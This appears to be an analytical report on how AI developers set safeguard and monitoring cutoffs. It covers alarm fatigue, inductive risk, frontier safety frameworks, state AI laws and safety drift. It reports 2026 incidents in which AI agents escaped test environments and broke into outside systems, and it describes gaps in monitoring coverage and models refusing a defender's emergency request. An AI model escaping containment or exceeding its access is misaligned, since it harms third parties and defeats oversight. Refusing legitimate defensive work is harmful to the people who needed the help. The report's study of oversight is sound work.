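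Raising the cutoff is still the right choice for that company. If it kept the lower cutoff and reviewed 500 of the 10,000 alerts at random, it would find about one bad transcript a day. But the staffing budget now determines the cutoff, and nobody has had to decide how bad it is to miss a bad transcript. If the agents' work doubles and the review team stays the same size, the company has to halve the false alarm rate to 0.025%, which makes the monitoring less sensitive even though nobody wanted that.

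A second automated stage helps a lot. Suppose a stronger, more expensive model investigates all 10,000 alerts from the lower cutoff, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. Staff would receive about 500 false alerts and 17 real ones, for about the same amount of work, and the stronger model would read only 1% of the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' 1% false positive rate for Fable 5's ratings of its own conversations would be workable with a second stage like this, but probably not if people had to read every alert.

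OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that run before a person responds: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The drawback is that nobody sees what the automated stages dismiss. In the example, they miss three bad transcripts a day, one at the first stage and two at the second. Staff who checked 500 of the dismissed alerts at random would have about a 10% chance of finding either of those two. Random checks would almost never find the third, which is among nearly a million transcripts that raised no alert. Monitoring therefore also needs tests in which the right answer is known. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks as well as audits of its current internal traffic.

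### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who hear too many needless alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, a problem hospital researchers call alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

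Other alarms are accurate but require no action, such as one for a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children on a hospital ward for *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, but were much faster for life-threatening heart rhythms.

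It is less clear that the needless alarms caused the slow responses. In a smaller 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours, but the 2017 study did not find this. The nurses may have learned, correctly, that most alarms could wait, rather than being worn out. The danger is much the same either way, because the rare alarm that matters may look like one that can wait.

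Hospitals can cut alarms by changing the settings. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial on a hospital unit in Boston. Staff widened the heart-rate limits and changed some self-silencing warnings into alarms that a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Because the trial only compared one unit before and after the changes, it can't rule out a small increase in missed emergencies.

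*Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia in the recovery room* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997), a randomised trial, compared alarms that sounded when a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with alarms set at 85%. The lower limit produced fewer alarms but more episodes of low oxygen. Some of the alarms that seemed unnecessary had presumably prompted staff to act before the patient got worse.

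Much of this should apply to people who review AI agents. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so most alerts will be false, and reviewers will learn to expect that. The oxygen trial is a warning against judging a new cutoff only by how many alerts it removes.

Monitoring AI agents differs from monitoring hospital patients in important ways. A nurse can often check a patient in seconds, while a reviewer may need an hour to understand what an agent did overnight. A second AI system can read every alert without getting tired, although it may share the first one's blind spots. An agent, unlike a patient, might try to hide signs of trouble from the monitor. Developers can often pause an agent with little disruption while they work out what an alarm means, so they can act on weaker evidence than a hospital, which can't pause a patient.

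### What OpenAI noticed in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
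| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, and later resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–12 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the activity |
| July 19 | A security alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

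OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm about eight days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026) also reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company did not know about the hack until a week after it happened.

The main monitoring failure was that OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests. It already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, and it ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work. Changing the cutoff would have made no difference here, because the monitors never processed the transcripts.

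OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* also noted. That is a good reason to remove a classifier that blocks hacking, which would distort the results, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only watches and alerts a person. Such a monitor would not have changed the models' scores unless somebody had to stop the test.

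OpenAI later found that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the result is probably somewhat inflated. OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, so it will probably do less well on the next incident.

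Better coverage might not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

On July 20, the day it connected its agents to the break-in, OpenAI also published its account of the long-running agent. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring limited access to that model several weeks earlier. That may well have been true, but it covered only one closely watched deployment, and the trouble occurred in tests that nobody was watching in the same way.

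The incident also showed that a strict safeguard can hinder an emergency response. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused, so the company used an open-source Chinese model instead.

### The pause and the monitoring of Astra

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed each part of the work once that part met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

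OpenAI's new monitoring rules cover models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. In August, OpenAI extended the rules to all internal use of Astra with tools. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet comply.

Under the new system, an agent can still run for an hour after OpenAI's monitors pick up something concerning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the check before a pause can take another 30. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. That would have been fast enough in July, if the monitors really had given more than a day's warning, but it might not be for an agent that already has the access it needs. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

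When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it extended the monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned customers that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The warning covered defensive cybersecurity, tasks that don't appear directly related to security, and long-running agents. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and it planned to keep calibrating them.

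False alarms disrupt some customers more than others. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review the action and continue. For a company that uses Astra through the API, the task stops, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume the conversation. The company might lose most of a day's work if the task stops after nine hours, but little if it stops after five minutes.

Asking users to review alerts also eases the shortage of reviewers, since each user adds some attention. Users know what they asked for, which OpenAI's staff often don't, but they also want the job finished. Someone who has clicked "continue" on ten false alarms may well click it on the next alert without reading it. API customers can have alerts sent to them too, although these name at most a category of concern and sometimes give no reason.

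OpenAI had already tuned the monitor for its long-running agent once. The first version was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of past sessions in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Replaying the same sessions and some new ones after each round of tuning would show whether the monitor was missing more as it interrupted less.

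Alert counts alone don't show how sensitive a monitor is. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may behave better, and its other test results support that. But a monitor that reads less revealing text will raise fewer alerts at the same cutoff, so some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Reviewers could check this by labelling a sample of both models' actions without seeing the models' reasoning.

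### Anthropic's wider monitoring

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own monitoring. On July 30, 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run in an outside organisation's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

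Sampling gives reasonable estimates of how often common events happen, but it is a poor way to catch rare ones. If three of a company's transcripts are bad and it reviews a random tenth of all its transcripts, it will miss all three about 73% of the time.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers a broader range of behaviour but may act only after the event. Anthropic can be quicker to stop a task here because a false alarm usually interrupts only one test run, which it can repeat.

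Anthropic made related changes elsewhere:

- It put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it.
- It extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.
- It began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.
- It asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run, and to tell the monitor what the exercise allows.

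The last change can make a monitor more accurate without moving its cutoff. Breaking into a server may be what the test requires or a serious incident, and a monitor can't reliably tell which without information about which servers belong to the test.

Anthropic also reran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that staff had misconfigured some sandboxes and that models had made use of these mistakes.

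More alerts are only useful if people take them seriously. In the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one the monitors flagged. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in use for too long. It doesn't say whether the reviewers were overloaded or careless, or whether the cases were just hard to judge.

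The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. It will probably need both. If stricter criteria double the time each review takes, a team that could handle 500 flags a day can handle only 250, and without a better monitor it would have to raise the cutoff again.

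## Who decides, and to whom they answer

When a review team raises a cutoff because it has more alerts than it can read, it also decides how much misbehaviour will go unseen. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether technical experts should make such judgements alone.

### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when the evidence falls short of proof. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wanted much more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

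In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists had disagreed about which borderline growths to count as tumours in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Counting the doubtful ones as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. The same problem arises with classifiers before anyone picks a cutoff, because somebody has to label borderline training examples as harmful or harmless.

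Applied to a caution parameter, the argument has four steps:

1. A cutoff trades one kind of error against another.
2. Deciding how many errors of one kind are worth one of the other is a value judgement.
3. The people who bear the errors have a claim to a say in that judgement.
4. So the developer should not decide alone.

The first step follows from the trade-off curve, since even with a very good classifier somebody has to choose a point on it.

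The second step is mostly right, though part of the weighing is factual, such as how many people a weapon would kill. Even a developer that knew all the facts would still have to make a value judgment about whether wrongly blocking 22,500 users is worse than answering one more attacker.

The third step goes beyond Rudner, who showed only that scientists make value judgements. As stated, it is also too broad. Customers don't get a vote when a restaurant stops serving fish, and most users whom a chatbot wrongly refuses are in a similar position, because they can go elsewhere. The claim is much stronger for people who would suffer from a miss, such as the pedestrian in front of Uber's test car or the population exposed to an engineered disease. They never agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by changing suppliers. A few false positives also do serious harm, as when Anthropic's models refused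 to help Hugging Face during a break-in.

The conclusion rules out a developer that answers to nobody, but it allows a developer to choose the number within limits that others have set.

### Can engineers just report the probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses; they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. For example, a weather forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain without knowing whether a listener is planning a wedding or watering a field.

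Rudner had already answered an objection like this one. To report that the probability is 30%, he argued, is to accept the hypothesis that it is 30%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This isn't very convincing, since a forecaster can hold a degree of belief without accepting a hypothesis about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. One reason is that advisers often have to express their beliefs on a standard scale, with terms such as "likely" and "very likely", and must decide which way to round.

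A classifier that has to block or allow a request within a second seems hard to reconcile with Jeffrey's view. If a service receives 10 million requests a day, reviewing them at a minute each would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Giving the probability to the user wouldn't help, because the user may be the attacker. The system has to make the decision itself, and its cutoff determines how it weighs blocking a harmless request against allowing a harmful one.

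Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if it happens in advance. Engineers can measure both error rates at 20 cutoffs and give the results to somebody else, who picks a cutoff. The classifier then applies that cutoff millions of times, so the need for speed doesn't force engineers to make the value judgement.

But engineers also influence the curve, because they choose the test attacks and settle the borderline labels. Google DeepMind's preferred probe did much worse on attacks rewritten as stories than on direct ones, so anyone who saw only the results for direct attacks would have chosen a cutoff based on bad information. The person who picks the cutoff needs to know how the engineers measured the errors, or needs advice from someone independent who does.

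### What each possible decision-maker knows and gains

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain from looser settings | Whether they pay for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The trade-off curve and recent failures | Fewer complaints, easier launches | Rarely |
| Executives | Costs, competitors, summaries of tests | Revenue and growth | Partly, through lawsuits and lost reputation |
| Business customers | Their own users and product | A product with fewer interruptions | Partly, if the harm happens in their product |
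| Users | What they are trying to do | More help | Seldom, unless they are the victims |
| Standards bodies | What experts at several companies know | Lower costs for member companies | No |
| Regulators | Company reports and incidents across the industry | Less pressure from industry | Through public blame |
| Courts | One case in great detail, often years later | Nothing | No, but they can make others pay |
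| Governments | Intelligence about attackers | Economic growth and useful tools for their own agencies | Through public blame and the cost of emergencies |

The people who best understand the trade-off between missed harms and false alarms work for a company that usually earns more when it blocks less. Its executives answer for a missed harm only if someone traces it to their product, which is much easier for a car crash than for a phishing email. The company also couldn't pay for the worst outcomes. If a company worth $100 billion contributed to $1 trillion of damage, others would bear at least nine-tenths of the cost.

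Adjustable filters give control to customers, who notice false positives quickly and may never hear about a miss. Standards bodies can pool knowledge that no single company has, though IEEE 2846 left the parameter values to developers.

Regulators have weaker reasons to prefer loose settings and may prefer settings that are too strict. An official who approves a system that then kills people will face an inquiry, but hardly anyone will complain to the regulator if the official's rules block a million homework questions. Regulators are also slow. This matters less for cars, because the physics of braking doesn't change, than for a classifier, which may need a new cutoff on the day somebody posts a jailbreak. A legal cutoff of 0.65 would be meaningless, because the same number could be much stricter or looser on another classifier. A regulator would have to limit error rates on a common test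 set instead.

Courts already have a rule similar to the one for choosing a cutoff. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Lawyers could apply this rule to a classifier by obtaining the developer's measurements. But a court usually acts after someone is hurt, and the judge or jury sees one victim but not the users a stricter setting would have blocked.

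Governments can act fast, as the United States did with its export controls on Fable in June 2026. They may know more than developers about what attackers are planning, but they know little about false positives. The classifier that followed those controls flagged routine debugging more often.

No single party has both the knowledge and the right incentives, so splitting the decision makes sense. For the gravest harms, a public body could set a maximum miss rate, and the developer could choose any setting that meets it. For mild insults or spam, where a miss usually does little damage, developers and customers can reasonably decide without that limit.

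### What twelve safety frameworks say

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results.

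The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

One criterion was whether the company had an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk. Nine companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or release models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer is one of the decision-makers or independently challenges them. The difference matters because someone who approved a release will find it awkward to report that it was a mistake.

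In an internal audit, employees outside the responsible team check whether the company's controls work. Seven companies scored zero on this, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. (The paper gives the number as nine in one place but names only seven.) Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it says its framework is subject to independent internal audit. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine the AI risks themselves or only whether staff followed procedure.

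The frameworks are clearer about who approves a launch, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. In the version scored, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, but the company's leaders could decide without the group, and the board could reverse their decisions. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but a later version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides.

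Engineers can change the cutoff at any time after the launch decision. A company could limit these changes by committing in its framework to a measurable target, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. No company scored above 10% for targets of this kind.

The study has important limits. It examined only documents, so a company with careful habits and a vague framework would score badly. It also checked whether commitments existed, not whether they were any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored. The results are good evidence of what companies had promised in writing, but weak evidence of what happens when an engineer wants to move a cutoff.

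### What the law requires when a safeguard changes

If a developer loosens its biology classifier and the detection rate falls from 95% to 90%, four laws and codes might apply.

| Law or code | Main duty when safeguards change | Does it apply to the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Update the report on the model if the change seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable | Indirectly, if the change is big enough |
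| California's SB 53 | Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification | Only if the framework mentions it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Keep the published framework up to date | Only if the framework mentions it |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, depending on what auditors examine |

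California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. The developer must explain in the framework how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, as METR notes. If the developer also promises a 95% detection rate there, Tuesday's change breaks the promise, and the developer must either reverse the change or publish and justify a new framework. If it promises only "robust safeguards", it probably doesn't have to publish anything. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the developer couldn't keep advertising the old rate.

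This gives developers a reason to stay vague. A company that writes down a number can be fined for missing it, while a competitor with no number runs much less risk. The fines are also small. Stelling and colleagues put California's maximum at $1 million per violation and add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

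New York's law also centres on published frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports are useful, but they come after something has gone badly wrong, so a looser cutoff wouldn't trigger one until it led to an incident.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would have no reason to look at Tuesday's change unless the framework covered it. An auditor who also checks whether the safeguards work would want to see both error rates.

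The European Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires measurable risk tiers but defines them mainly by what a model can do. It comes closer to addressing the cutoff by requiring developers to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which describes the safeguards and argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. A fall in detection from 95% to 40% would surely undermine that argument, but a fall to 90% might not, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Five small falls in a row could each seem too minor to report.

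### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model can't check that.

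Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

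These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could criticise the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding anything the report left out.

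Deeper access has already led to some public disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what was redacted, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

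OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

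Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily.

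Because the programmes are voluntary, a company can presumably end them or decline to renew them. A six-week visit can show what the settings are at the time but is a poor way to detect a cutoff that moves slightly every month. The evaluators can advise the company and, within the limits on publication, tell the public, but they have no power to change a setting.

### How much to keep secret

Publishing a safeguard's settings can help attackers, but some details help them much more than others. An attacker who learns that the cutoff is 0.65 gains almost nothing without also seeing the scores. If the system showed a score for every request, the attacker could keep rewording a prompt and watch its score fall from 0.80 to 0.72 and then to 0.63, below the cutoff. A table of miss rates by type of attack would also be valuable, since it would show which type to try first.

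Monitoring rules are more sensitive. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and some criminals respond by making several smaller deposits. If an AI company announced that it reviews an account after five flags, a careful attacker would open a new account after four.

The case for secrecy is weaker where attackers are few. Hardly anyone could misuse the knowledge that a self-driving car assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and other road users have good reason to want the figure. Commercial secrecy protects the company from competitors, which may be legitimate, but it doesn't protect the public from criminals.

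Hiding everything also has drawbacks. If a developer publishes neither its settings nor its error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better or the cutoff got looser, and they can't object to a change they don't know about. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are immature, so auditors have no settled standard to apply, and other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the methods.

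One compromise is to show the sensitive material to an auditor in confidence. The developer would give the auditor a dated record of every change to a cutoff, including who approved it and both error rates before and after the change, measured on the same test set. The auditor would publish whether misses had risen and whether the system still met its limit, but would keep the attacks and detailed miss rates private. The European Code already works partly like this, because the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks while the public may get only a summary. California lets developers redact what they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

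In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, though she accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

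Byrne has a good point, though each extra copy of the evidence makes a leak more likely, and a committee of politicians may be less able than METR to interpret it. For a classifier's cutoff, the committee would need to know how many harmful requests the developer expects to miss and who agreed to that number, but it wouldn't need the attacks or the scores.

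## Why caution parameters loosen, and when loosening is right

A developer can choose a cutoff carefully, have an outside auditor check it, and find two years later that it has become much looser, though nobody decided to loosen it. Researchers have studied this kind of change for decades in chemical plants, ferries, aircraft and spacecraft. Their theories help explain why safety settings loosen, but they also make it easy to mistake a sensible correction for the start of a disaster.

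### Four theories of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave one of the best-known accounts of why caution loosens. He described everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the organisation, crossing another gives staff more work than they can accept, and crossing the third may cause an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, so over time the work tends to move towards the accident boundary.

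Backup protections make this loosening hard to see. If a plant has three protections and someone skips one, nothing happens, so nobody notices. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

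Two teams at an AI company could each loosen a safeguard because they rely on the other's. The classifier team raises its cutoff because the monitor will catch whatever gets through. A few months later, the monitoring team raises its own cutoff because the classifier already blocks the worst requests. Each decision is reasonable if the other team's safeguard stays as it was.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and in 1996 described a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see equipment behave in a way its designers did not intend. They analyse the behaviour, decide the risk is acceptable, and then judge the next anomaly against this new normal. Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's procedures, so an auditor looking for broken rules would have missed the problem.

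Scott Snook, a US Army officer, developed the idea of practical drift to explain how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had gradually adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. The adaptations did no harm until the units had to coordinate and each expected the others to follow the original rules.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, uses the phrase "drift into failure" for a slow movement, in small steps, towards the limits of safe operation under pressure from scarcity and competition. One of his cases involves the greasing interval for a screw that moves part of an airliner's tail, a number much like a caution parameter. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By the late 1990s, after several extensions, Alaska Airlines was greasing it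 about every 2,550 hours. The worn threads failed on a flight in January 2000, and all 88 people on board died.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights too, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that management never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle while the problem remained unsolved.

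The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, examined the reasoning behind this. On one earlier flight, the ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected that NASA was using the term "safety factor" strangely. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads or weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

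NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to measurements, and some of those measurements were twice what the formula predicted. So if the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two-thirds was quite possible. That would cut the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5, before counting the uncertainty in the formula's other numbers.

The same mistake is possible with a classifier. Suppose a classifier is supposed to block all eight questions in a set of dangerous ones, and the company counts a jailbreak as serious when it gets answers to six. If a tester gets answers to two, the classifier has a weakness its designers don't understand, and the next attacker may get much further. The mistake would be to say that the attack was only a third of the way to being serious.

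Feynman found a similar pattern in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. The earliest cracks in turbine blades appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA let blades run for up to that long, which removed the factor of two.

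NASA then counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely, not if it cracked. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. This was a change of scope, whereas the new time limit was a looser setting. Feynman accepted that the engines might still be safe, since inspectors could replace cracked blades before they broke, but he doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast the cracks grew.

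Officials also relied on the shuttle's record of 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident, but 24 straight successes can rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The flights could not have shown which estimate was right. Feynman compared the reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reason to think the next is safe.

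### The argument for drift in AI

The case for expecting the same thing in AI has four premises:

1. Developers see false positives at once, while misses are rare or come to light late.
2. The people who tune a safeguard answer mainly for what others can see.
3. They take each loosening that causes no accident as proof that it was safe.
4. They have no fixed reference point that would show how far the setting has moved.

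If all four are true, a setting will tend to loosen until an accident stops it.

The first premise is partly right. Blocked users complain quickly, while the victim of a miss may never learn which model was involved. But many people look for jailbreaks, some publicise them, and developers pay people to find misses. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 reached the US government within three days of the launch. The premise is more convincing for misses on plainly worded requests near the edge of what the rules allow, because nobody earns a bounty or a reputation by reporting them.

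*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives some support to the second premise. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on running its safeguards, lists handling complaints about false positives and deciding customers' requests for exemptions among the tasks of keeping classifiers in place. People harmed by something a classifier missed don't file similar complaints or requests.

However, one visible miss can harm a company more than thousands of complaints. Fable 5 was off the market for more than two weeks after Amazon's report, and anyone who worked at Anthropic that June will probably remember it when proposing a looser cutoff. This suggests that pressure to loosen is steady, while pressure to tighten is occasional and sudden. Fable's safeguards have roughly followed that pattern: they were suddenly tightened in July, then loosened three times by November. But one model's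 history over five months is not much evidence.

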